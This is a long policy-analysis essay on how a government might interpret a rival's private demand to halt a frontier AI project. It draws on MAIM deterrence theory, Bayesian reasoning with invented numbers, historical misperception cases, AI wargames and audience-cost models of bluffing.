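# How a rival would interpret a private warning about its AI project

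## What a private warning about an AI project is

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence can object to each other's projects in private as well as in public. Suppose that an envoy meets a rival's national security adviser, with no press and no joint statement. The envoy names a training programme at one of the rival country's AI companies and says that the envoy's government will take steps of its own unless the programme stops before its next stage begins. The adviser has until evening to tell the head of government what the visit meant. The warning may be an empty threat, or it may show that spies have got inside the company or that an attack is close. Whatever the envoy meant, the adviser may decide that the country should speed up the programme and hide it.

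A private warning is a demand, made out of public view, by one state that another halt or slow a frontier AI project, with a stated or implied consequence for refusing. A frontier AI project is one that aims to build the most capable systems yet. The state that gives the warning is the sender. The recipient is usually the rival's government, but the sender could also directly warn the lab, which is the company or institute that runs the project.

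### The parts of the message

A warning has to contain a demand and a consequence. A message with no demand only passes on news, and one with no consequence is a request. Both the demand and the consequence can be vague. "Stop" might mean permanently switching off a cluster of chips or leaving out one experiment, and a recipient who is willing to comply still has to find out which.

The sender can also set a deadline, from which the recipient learns how long it has and can guess when the sender thinks the danger begins. It can give an assurance, which is a promise not to attack if the recipient complies. Without one, the recipient has little reason to give in, since it might stop the project and be attacked anyway. With AI, the recipient will probably also want a promise that the sender won't use the pause to pull ahead with its own models. As evidence, the sender can show a satellite picture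 or a count of chips, or just mention the internal name of a training run.

Several other messages resemble a private warning. In November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the chief of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could attack US-linked data centres in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes on Iran (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). That threat was public and meant to prevent air strikes, and Rezaei did not ask anyone to stop training a model. A diplomatic protest puts an objection on record, and the protesting state may seek nothing further. An ultimatum has a fixed deadline and an explicit penalty. An envoy can deliver one privately, so it is best treated as the most forceful kind of private warning.

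A state that offers to negotiate asks something of both sides. President Trump described an understanding of this kind on 20 November 2026, when he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (discussed in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). In an accident alert, the state with the troubled project informs everyone else. The two countries have agreed on a channel "for AI incidents", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Real messages will mix these types, and a warning with a generous enough assurance is close to an offer to negotiate.

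### Why a state would send one

The best-known argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a technology entrepreneur. They consider a state that races to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state keeps control of the AI, it might build weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces. If it loses control, the AI endangers everybody. They argue that rivals will threaten to sabotage the project because either outcome puts their survival at stake. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

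If this is right, the recipient of a warning will find it very hard to reassure the sender, because proof that the lab has its system firmly under control would ease the sender's fear of an accident but increase its fear of domination.

Hendrycks and colleagues put most stress on the danger of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. They imagine one AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this only made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Labs have moved some way in this direction. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude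 was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured, so this is not yet a recursion, but a rival's analysts could still extrapolate from those two figures and start to worry.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which a week's lead brings supremacy. A country's standing depends on the size of the gap, so a country whose models stay nearly as good as the leader's is unlikely to lose it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney nonetheless gives a probability of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone reaches superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the general argument that small gaps matter little by saying that recursive AI development could turn a lead of months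 into one that nobody can close. So the motive to warn is probably strongest in a state that is somewhat behind and thinks the gap is about to widen.

A state that wants a rival's AI project stopped might send a private warning before trying sabotage, partly because a warning takes little effort and the sender can still take harsher action if it fails. Privacy also helps the recipient, because a government that gives way in private can give its public some other reason. Delaney mentions that Washington, for example, could say it was holding back because of its own safety concerns. A refusal is useful to the sender too. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival that dismisses demands for transparency and hardens its project will have confirmed its hostile intentions, and that other states could then justify stronger measures.

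### Deterrence and compellence

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a form of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence in a standard way, as dissuading another party from taking an unwanted action. Compellence is using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The warning "Do not begin a recursion" is an attempt at deterrence, while the envoy in the scene above is attempting compellence, because the envoy wants a running programme shut down.

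The difference between deterrence and compellence matters because compliance looks different in each case. A state that gives in to deterrence carries on as before, and it can always say that it never meant to cross the line. A state that gives in to compellence has to switch off something it has already paid for, and its staff will notice and may ask who gave the order. Compellence also needs some kind of deadline, since a recipient that promises to stop "soon" has conceded nothing. Most private warnings about AI would contain some of both, because the sender would want the recipient to stop the current run and not start the next one.

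Either way, the recipient has to believe the threat. MIRI divides credibility into capability (having the technical means to carry out the threat) and will (being ready to do so despite the harm to oneself). Writers on coercion call the second "resolve", and a threat that the sender does not intend to carry out is a bluff. Some analysts doubt that states would carry out this kind of sabotage. MIRI also distinguishes denial, where the sender threatens to make the project fail, from punishment, where the sender threatens to hurt the recipient elsewhere so that it would be worse off even if the project succeeded. The envoy's "steps of its own" could mean denial or punishment.

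MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and a warning can help meet only some of them. It can tell the recipient which line not to cross, and it may persuade them that the sender is willing to enforce it. If the envoy brings evidence, the warning may also show that the sender can see what the lab is doing. But the sender must already be able to stop the project, and the penalty must outweigh what the recipient could gain by continuing. When that gain might be lasting global dominance, MIRI doubts that delaying the project through sabotage would be enough.

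MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, meaning that a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat. A warning under MAIM therefore rests on the sender's estimate of what the project will become, and the recipient may sincerely think that estimate is wrong.

### The escalation ladder

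Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts from the mildest to the gravest, with a threshold between each rung and the next. From the bottom up:

1. A state spies on AI developers' workplace communications, on their staff's devices and on their facilities.
2. Beyond the covert sabotage threshold, it steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secretly degrades the training runs of destabilizing projects, or uses cyberattacks to make GPUs, the chips that do the training, fail more often.
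3. Beyond the overt sabotage threshold, it launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and deletes code.
4. Beyond the kinetic threshold, it attacks the data centres or power plants physically.
5. Beyond the threshold of broader hostilities, it attacks many data centres on a large scale, or threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The escalation ladder has no rung for a private warning. It goes straight from spying to sabotage, and threats appear only at the very top, where they concern other assets. This is odd, because Hendrycks and colleagues want ladders to be clearly communicated and each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack. They also write that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand transparency from its rival, including inspection, and a state would have to put that demand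 into words. Hendrycks and Khoja call for ongoing dialogue between states and add that where communication fails, a state can use early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, but they do not say where on the ladder a private demand to stop belongs.

A state could send a private warning about an AI project at almost any stage of escalation. It might have done nothing but spy, it might have tried covert tampering that failed to slow the lab down, or it might already have chosen its targets for a missile strike. The envoy might use the same words in every case, and the recipient has no agreed escalation ladder that shows what usually comes next. I think this uncertainty causes most of the difficulty in interpreting such a warning.

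MIRI points out that a threat to sabotage a project if it crosses some line is credible only if the sender can see the line being crossed, which may require the same inspections the threat is meant to secure. MIRI suggests instead threatening targets the sender can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets outside AI. It says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

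### Where the evidence has to come from

No private warning of this kind appears to have come to light by early December 2026, and the exchanges on record are public. In September, Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). China's foreign ministry also hit back at Anthropic's CEO, who had urged Washington to curb China's AI capabilities (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate over slowing down wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). None of these was a state's private demand with a consequence attached, but they suggest the suspicion that an American envoy would meet in Beijing.

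After Iran named a planned ten-square-mile AI campus near Abu Dhabi as a target, the United Arab Emirates is replacing it with smaller, hardened and dispersed sites, as Stan reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). This is a response to the threat of missiles, so it gives little guidance on how a government would treat a private demand to stop its AI project.

The lack of public reports of a private warning is weak evidence that nobody has sent one, because a warning that worked might leave no trace for years. In 2025, MIRI asked why the world was not already seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls, and left the question open.

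That leaves nuclear programmes and crisis diplomacy. States have tried to stop rivals' dangerous projects and have passed demands to each other under pressure, and archives and memoirs sometimes reveal what each side thought. Writers on MAIM already use this history. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's. The record is biased because warnings that failed and led to crises are easier to find than those that governments quietly obeyed. The analogy with AI also fails in at least three ways.

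An AI project is harder to inspect than an enrichment plant, which has a fairly specific purpose and handles uranium that inspectors can weigh. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but their images don't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic explains that it is reporting its measurements to give the public and governments better visibility.

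A foreign sender needs that visibility too. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a world of mutual sabotage threats stays stable only while states can see much of each other's projects. They think visibility is probably high today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

Governments pressured over their nuclear weapons programmes generally ran those programmes and could order them to stop. Delaney notes that in the United States, independent companies make many of the key decisions about AI. A president might therefore first learn of a training run from the foreign envoy who wants it stopped. MIRI adds that a government may let its companies continue because it fears that any intervention would hurt its chance of winning the AI race.

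AI projects have no agreed red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear one, a nuclear attack. Even a nuclear programme has recognisable milestones, such as a test explosion, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. MIRI quotes Hendrycks's example of a red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. By Soni's account, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A fleet of that size therefore already exists, and whether it crosses Hendrycks's line depends on what counts as "fully automated".

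Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair reply when the aim is to make a rival generally cautious, but it helps much less with a demand to stop work already under way. Without a defined threshold, a lab cannot know where to stop, and its government cannot prove that the lab has complied.

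## Four readings and how a recipient would weigh them

The adviser who has until evening to explain the envoy's visit could interpret the warning in four ways. Each interpretation, or reading, covers what the warning shows about the sender and what response it calls for.

| Reading | What the recipient concludes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | The sender does not intend to carry out its threat. | Will the sender act? |
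| Disclosure of spying | The sender has secret knowledge of the project. | How does the sender know? |
| Prelude to attack | The sender will attack anyway, and the warning is a last step or a pretext. | Has the sender already decided? |
| Reason to speed up and hide | The project is safer if the lab finishes it early and out of sight. | What should we do now? |

Because the readings answer different questions, a recipient can hold several at once. The adviser might think that the envoy is bluffing, that a spy in the lab supplied the name of the training run, and that the lab should move to a hidden site before the sender becomes willing to attack. Only bluff and prelude exclude each other, since a state that has decided to attack isn't bluffing. An adviser who rejects both would conclude that the threat is real and that the recipient can avert it by stopping. None of the four readings covers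 this conclusion, though it is presumably the one a sincere sender wants the recipient to reach.

The answer to one question can also change the answer to another. If an envoy quotes a training run's internal name, the recipient learns of a leak and may think an attack more likely, because a state that can see inside the lab has a better chance of disrupting it. Whether to speed up and hide is a decision, so it depends on the other answers and on how much the recipient values the project.

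### A worked example

Whether the sender will act, and whether it has already decided, depend on what kind of sender it is. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how a warning should change the recipient's estimate of which kind it faces. Suppose there are three kinds: a resolved sender, which attacks only if the recipient refuses; a bluffer, which never attacks; and a committed sender, which attacks whatever happens.

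The numbers here are invented. Before the visit, the recipient gives these types probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which are its priors. It also estimates how likely each type would be to send a private warning at all: 0.6 for a resolved sender, 0.4 for a bluffer and 0.1 for a committed one. Then

P(type | warning) = P(type) × P(warning | type) ÷ P(warning).

The overall chance of a warning is 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.40. Dividing each part by that total gives the posteriors, the probabilities that the recipient should hold after receiving the warning. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a case where committed senders often warn as a pretext.

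| Sender | Prior | Chance of warning | Posterior | Chance of warning, with pretexts | Posterior, with pretexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Bluffer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Committed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

If warnings are not used as pretexts, receiving one lowers the probability that the sender has already decided to attack from 0.20 to 0.05, because senders who have decided to attack seldom warn. If no envoy had come, the same calculation would have raised the probability to 0.30.

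The chance of an attack if the recipient refuses (resolved plus committed) is 0.50 both before and after the visit. The visit raises the part of that risk the recipient could avert by complying from 0.30 to 0.45. On these numbers, the warning doesn't make the sender more dangerous, but it makes compliance more useful, leaving aside what the recipient would give up by complying.

Some theory supports the low figure for committed senders. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a crisis in which a threatened state can prepare to fight as well as give in or refuse. A highly resolved state may then give no warning, because a warning would lose it the advantage of surprise. Some of the resulting wars are avoidable, because the other side would have complied with a demand. Surprise probably matters at least as much in sabotage, because a lab that expects an intrusion can copy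 its model weights elsewhere and search its systems for malware.

But the same argument applies to resolved senders, so 0.6 may be too high for them. If the figure were 0.3, the posterior probabilities would be about 0.29 that the sender is resolved, 0.65 that it is bluffing and 0.06 that it is committed, so most warnings would be empty.

In the example, bluffers warn less often than resolved senders because even a private threat can harm the sender. In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany privately replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Because the reply was private, Germany faced no domestic audience cost, which is the political damage from backing down from a threat others know about. Russia still expected Germany to support Austria from then on. Trager argues that this was because such a reply could damage Germany's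 relations with Russia, a risk that a state with little at stake would not have taken.

Now suppose committed senders warn with probability 0.5, because they want to be able to claim afterwards that they gave the rival a way out. The posteriors become about 0.38, 0.42 and 0.21 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). Only the recipient's belief about how committed senders behave has changed, while the envoy, the words and the priors are the same.

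A warning makes a type more probable if that type warns more often than senders do on average. The committed sender's probability of warning was at first 0.1, far below the average of 0.40. With pretexts included, it is 0.5, just above the new average of 0.48. The warning therefore no longer reassures the recipient, and it is almost no evidence of whether an attack is already decided. Complying would now leave a 0.21 chance of attack instead of 0.05, so the recipient has more reason to want a believable assurance.

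An adviser who feared the sender more from the start might swap two of the priors, giving 0.2 to a bluffer and 0.5 to a committed sender. The probability of a committed sender after the warning would then be 0.16 if attackers seldom warn and 0.49 if they often do. So two advisers who argue about how hostile the sender is may really need to settle whether states that have decided to attack give notice first.

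Real priors would also depend on what the recipient thinks the sender can do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the US research organisation RAND, argues that the basic threat in MAIM isn't credible. An official who agrees would start with a high probability that the warning is a bluff and need a lot of evidence to lower it.

### How officials read signals

Bayes' rule assumes that the recipient knows its own priors and weighs each piece of evidence correctly. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) draws on psychology and diplomatic history to argue that decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe. In an experiment he cites, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. People took longer to recognise the miscoloured cards and sometimes mistook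 them for normal ones.

Jervis doesn't think this is necessarily irrational. A government that revised its whole view of a rival after every stray report would be easy to deceive. He points out that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into a fixed theory just as Neville Chamberlain did, and that Churchill's theory happened to be right.

Finland's 1939 debate over a Soviet demand for a military base closely resembles the adviser's problem. Finns who thought granting the base would have grave consequences also believed the Soviets would drop the demand if Finland stood firm, while Finns who thought a concession tolerable believed the Soviets would fight. How much a base would harm Finland had little bearing on whether Moscow was bluffing, but people's opinions on the two questions went together. Jervis judges that those who favoured concessions were probably right on both points, and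 the Soviet Union did invade.

In the example, some Finns seem to have judged the threat empty partly because of what they would lose by complying. A minister whose career depends on an AI project could easily do the same. The adviser should be wary of any briefing that calls compliance ruinous and the threat a bluff, unless it gives separate evidence for each claim.

A recipient may also understand a warning differently from how the sender meant it. On 27 November 1941 Washington told General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was chiefly worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that, although he served the same government and spoke the same language. A rival government has quite different worries, and if it is already hunting for spies, it may take an envoy's hint about "steps of its own" mainly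 as a sign that it has a leak. The hint's drafters will probably think it clearer than it is because, as Jervis suggests, people who have spent a long time on a decision know what pattern to look for in the message.

Evidence can seem to confirm one reading while fitting the others equally well. Before Germany attacked Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading toward Norway. They expected Germany to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation, although an invasion fleet would have begun on the same course. A satellite picture of the lab could be similarly ambiguous. A resolved sender might show it to prove that the threat is serious, a bluffer to look resolved, and a committed sender to build a case for the attack. If all three are equally likely to show it, the picture should not change the recipient's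 estimate of which of them it faces.

Jervis also proposes that governments tend to see others as more hostile and better coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their capitals were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each capital assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's conduct was official policy. If criminals happened to break into the lab's network in the week of the envoy's visit, the recipient might well treat the two events as one plan and conclude that an attack had begun. Jervis illustrates these hypotheses but does not measure how often each mistake occurs, so they are more useful for identifying possible errors than for judging how likely those errors are.

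Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) is more systematic. She studied over 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out what officials used as evidence of an adversary's long-term intentions. Her three cases are British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term. One theory predicted that officials would look at military strength. Another predicted that they would look at actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a war, and ignore mere talk.

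Neither theory explained everyone's judgments. Intelligence organisations relied mostly on military capabilities, which they had the most practice counting. Political leaders paid more attention to the adversary's actions, and they also trusted private assurances and their own impressions from personal meetings.

After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote that he seemed a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs had estimated from the pace of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Germany went to war in September 1939, so both the personal impression and the military estimate misled the people who relied on them.

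By mid-1988 Reagan had come to believe that Soviet aims had changed, partly because of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and partly because he had met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and liked him. The American intelligence estimates that Yarhi-Milo examined did not change until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, never changed his mind.

Carter's advisers had also disagreed about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter, who thought he had reached an understanding with Leonid Brezhnev that June, felt betrayed and concluded that the Soviets were bent on expansion. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as largely defensive. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had decided that the Soviets were expansionist well before the invasion.

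A private warning is the kind of vivid, personal event that leaders in these cases found persuasive. A head of government might judge it by the envoy's tone, or by how the sender's leader behaved at dinner a month earlier. The intelligence service would probably look at the sender's cyber units and strike forces. The leader could conclude that the sender is bluffing while the service reports that an attack is possible, and both could be right, because a state may be able to attack without intending to.

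Yarhi-Milo contrasts her findings with Bayesian models, in which two people with the same prior beliefs and the same uncertainty respond alike to new evidence. But some of the stubbornness she found is compatible with Bayes' rule. If an adviser in the worked example thinks that all three types of sender are equally likely to warn, the envoy's visit leaves the adviser's priors unchanged. Weinberger took a similar view of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, since he thought that even an aggressive Soviet Union might have withdrawn.

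All the officials in Yarhi-Milo's cases served Western democracies and were judging undemocratic adversaries, because other governments' records were not good enough for the comparison. She also studied beliefs about long-term aims, not responses to a single threat. Her results are a fair guide to how Washington might handle a warning from Beijing, but applying them to Beijing takes some guesswork.

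### What the recipient believes about AI

The recipient also has to understand why anyone would attack a computer project. A government that expects AI to be only a useful industry will struggle to believe that another state feels mortally threatened by a training run. It will look for another motive, such as protecting the sender's own companies. The Chinese experts in the Global Times, who suspected containment, were already reasoning this way. The suspicion predates the current AI race. In 2013 Yarhi-Milo quoted a report that Beijing regarded American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth".

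Jervis distinguishes three ways a concept can be absent, and they fit superintelligence well. A government may have no such concept at all. It may know the concept but doubt that anything real corresponds to it. Or it may accept that superintelligence is possible but not believe that this project could produce it, much as British and French leaders in the 1930s knew there could be another Napoleon but did not think Hitler was one. Jervis expects a missing concept to be the hardest to correct and a concept that seems not to apply to be the easiest. An envoy with evidence about one lab might persuade a government of the last kind, but a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction would first have to be convinced that it is possible.

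Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In *Against racing to AGI*, they argue that MAIM can slow AI development without escalation only if the main states already believe in it. Each state must expect a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation if it pushes ahead. Whether it expects this depends mostly on whether it thinks its rivals regard AI beyond some point as extremely dangerous, or as a source of decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to take control over everyone else.

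A recipient could think superintelligence is nonsense and still take the warning seriously, as long as it believes the sender is sincere. But sincerity is hard to show. If the sender's own labs are moving as fast as they can, the recipient will doubt that the sender fears the technology, although the sender might fear it only in a rival's hands.

Suppose the recipient in the worked example cannot imagine anyone going to war over AI, and starts with a probability of 0.94 for a bluffer, 0.05 for a resolved sender and 0.01 for a committed one. If each type of sender is as likely to warn as before, the visit raises the probability of a resolved sender only to about 0.07. The recipient will very probably refuse, even if the threat is real and it has followed Bayes' rule correctly.

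Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from nuclear history the worry that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. They also describe the opposite danger, in which a state considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival's most advanced system is being trained there. The state might make this mistake because its rival has started to hide its work, so a recipient that takes the warning as a reason to hide could cause it.

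Talks before a crisis could reduce the gap in beliefs. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks (CNAS, 2026). Each government could use the channel to learn what the other fears before either sends a warning. But shared beliefs won't always favour restraint. A recipient that comes to accept that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance will understand the warning better but will also have more to gain from ignoring it.

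### What wargames have tested

A wargame could give players a private warning and record how they interpret it. No published AI exercise appears to have done this, but some have come close.

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise begins with a report from US intelligence that China has chosen to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. The players advise the American president, with a simulated national security adviser as facilitator. In the second turn, a leading US company asks for government support because it has passed a threshold it calls AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise.

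Players' recommendations depended on their beliefs about AI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues mention no private demand to halt in their summary, and every player was on the American side, so nobody had to interpret one on Beijing's behalf. The exercise is better evidence about when a state might want to send a warning, but it is limited there too, because players brought their own beliefs about AI and may have differed in other ways.

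*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of Robot Insurgency, another RAND exercise in which players advise the president as a simulated committee of senior officials. Girven, also writing for RAND, counts 52 sessions in the wider programme, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. But because all the players are on one side, these sessions cannot show how a rival would interpret a message.

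Intelligence Rising, a game developed separately from RAND's, does have opposing teams, typically four, which represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes escalate to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Axios does not describe players privately demanding a halt first.

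TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session, played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The higher risk was the moderator's judgement, so it is not evidence of what China would do.

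Exercises of this kind can show which considerations players notice and where they disagree, but not how likely a real government is to judge a warning to be a bluff. Players don't lose a real lab if they comply or a real war if they misjudge, and a team of Americans playing China may reproduce American ideas about China.

A more useful exercise would give many teams the same basic warning and vary one thing at a time. Some teams could receive a briefing that takes superintelligence seriously and others a sceptical one. Some warnings could include the internal name of a training run. Before the team talked, each player would write down how likely it was that the warning was a bluff and how likely it was that an attack had already been decided on, so that the organisers could separate the effect of the message from the influence of the most vocal player.

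## The warning as a bluff

The adviser's easiest answer is that the envoy is bluffing. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A sender that would never attack still gains if the recipient stops, so it has a motive to pretend.
2. A private message costs nothing to send.
3. If the recipient refuses, the sender can drop the matter, and its own public will never know that it backed down.
4. A bluffer is therefore as likely as a resolved sender to give a private warning, so the warning shows nothing about resolve.

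Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that the warning is not evidence of the sender's resolve. An adviser who feared an attack before the warning should fear it just as much afterward.

To conclude that the envoy is bluffing, the adviser also needs the premise that the sender chose not to make its threat in public, where dropping it would have been harder.

### Audience costs

In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of why public threats are harder to drop than private ones. In his account, leaders who back down in front of voters or allies suffer political damage, known as audience costs.

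Suppose attacking would leave the sender worse off by w than letting the project continue, and dropping the threat would leave it worse off by a. If the rival refuses to comply, the sender attacks if w is less than a. When the threat is private, a is roughly zero, so the sender attacks only if it already preferred to. Now suppose w is 30 and a public threat carries an audience cost of 50. The sender will attack, although it would have backed down if the threat had been private. If w were 80, the sender would still back down, and the prospect of losing 50 might persuade it not to make the threat at all. Public threats are therefore more believable, because publicity commits some senders to attacking and deters others from bluffing.

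In Fearon's model, audience costs also grow the longer a public standoff lasts. Each government knows its own cost of war but not its rival's, and it learns something about the rival's cost when the rival refuses to back down. Audience costs don't build up in this way after a private warning.

Fearon called this tying hands. He contrasted it with sinking costs, which means paying up front for something a bluffer would think too expensive, such as moving troops. A private statement does neither, so the standard theory ranks it below both public statements and actions, as Katagiri and Min (2018) note in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*. Thomas Schelling, whose work on coercion Fearon built on, wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary", a line that Trager quotes as typical of the field.

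Scholars dispute how large audience costs are, and some doubt that publics punish empty threats much at all. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment with 1,203 US citizens in which both public and private threats made people think a country would stand firm. Public threats did more, but the effect was small. The respondents were ordinary citizens judging an imaginary crisis, so the result is only a rough guide to what a national security adviser would think.

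### Why a doubtful threat can still work

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, accepts that secrecy makes a threat less credible but argues that it can be just as compelling. In Kurizaki's model, both the sender and the recipient have a domestic audience. A simplified version, with invented numbers, has three moves:

1. The sender says nothing, warns in private or threatens in public.
2. The recipient stops the project or refuses.
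3. If the recipient refuses, the sender attacks or drops the demand.

The recipient would lose 100 if it were attacked and 40 if it stopped quietly. It would lose 70 if it gave in to a public threat, because its own people would see it back down. Before the game starts, the recipient thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the sender is the kind that would attack after a refusal.

We can solve such a game by starting at the last move. A bluffer whose private warning has failed drops it and loses nothing. Bluffers therefore warn as readily as resolved senders do, and the recipient's estimate of the probability that the sender is resolved stays at 0.5. If the recipient refused, it would lose an average of 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than the 40 it would lose by stopping, so it stops.

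Suppose the sender goes public, and the audience cost is so high that even a reluctant sender would attack after a refusal. The recipient is sure that an attack would follow, so it stops, because 70 is less than 100. It also stopped after the private threat, which was half as credible.

If the recipient would lose 110 by giving in publicly, it would refuse the public threat, and the sender would have to attack even though it never wanted to. The private warning would still have worked. A serious sender can therefore have a good reason to warn privately, so the adviser can't treat that choice as a sign of weakness.

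Private warnings work only on a government that is already worried, however. If the recipient had initially put the chance that the sender would follow through at 0.3, its average loss from refusing would have been 30, and it would have ignored the warning. As Trager summarises the result, Kurizaki's private threats don't raise the recipient's estimate of that chance, but they don't reduce it to zero either.

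### What a bluff costs the sender

Other scholars reply that a private bluff can still hurt the state that makes it. Even if the public never hears the threat, the recipient does, and will find out that it was empty when nothing happens. Anne Sartori argues that states therefore hesitate to bluff even in private, because they will have other disputes with the same rival, which will be less likely to believe them when they are serious if it has caught them bluffing before. Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith add that elections can strengthen this incentive not to bluff in democracies, since voters choose who speaks for the country.

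Critics such as Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that a reputation for honesty matters so much. Trager thinks the diplomatic record mostly supports Sartori, although reputation can't explain the German reply to Russia in 1876.

A reputation for honesty is worth protecting only if there will be later disputes. A sender that expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently might regard this dispute as the last one that matters, and so have little reason to protect its credibility. It would also have more reason to attack. Sartori's argument applies better to a warning about an intermediate project, especially if the envoy uses a channel that both governments want to keep. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and an empty threat sent through it would make the next genuine alert easier to dismiss.

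Vague language weakens the incentive to be honest. An envoy who promises "steps of our own" can later point to almost anything, perhaps a new export restriction, and claim that the government kept its word. If the envoy names the consequence and the date, the recipient can check whether the government followed through.

A threat can also damage relations if the recipient believes it, which is why Trager thinks Bismarck's reply was credible. Trager compares this to a job interview. An airline pays pilots more than flight stewards, so applicants have a reason to exaggerate their flying experience, but few people who can't fly would want to be believed and put at the controls. An applicant's claim is therefore some evidence of experience, even though it takes no effort to make.

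The Russian diplomat Kartsov later recalled that Bismarck's warning had made Russia give up the idea of declaring war on Austria.

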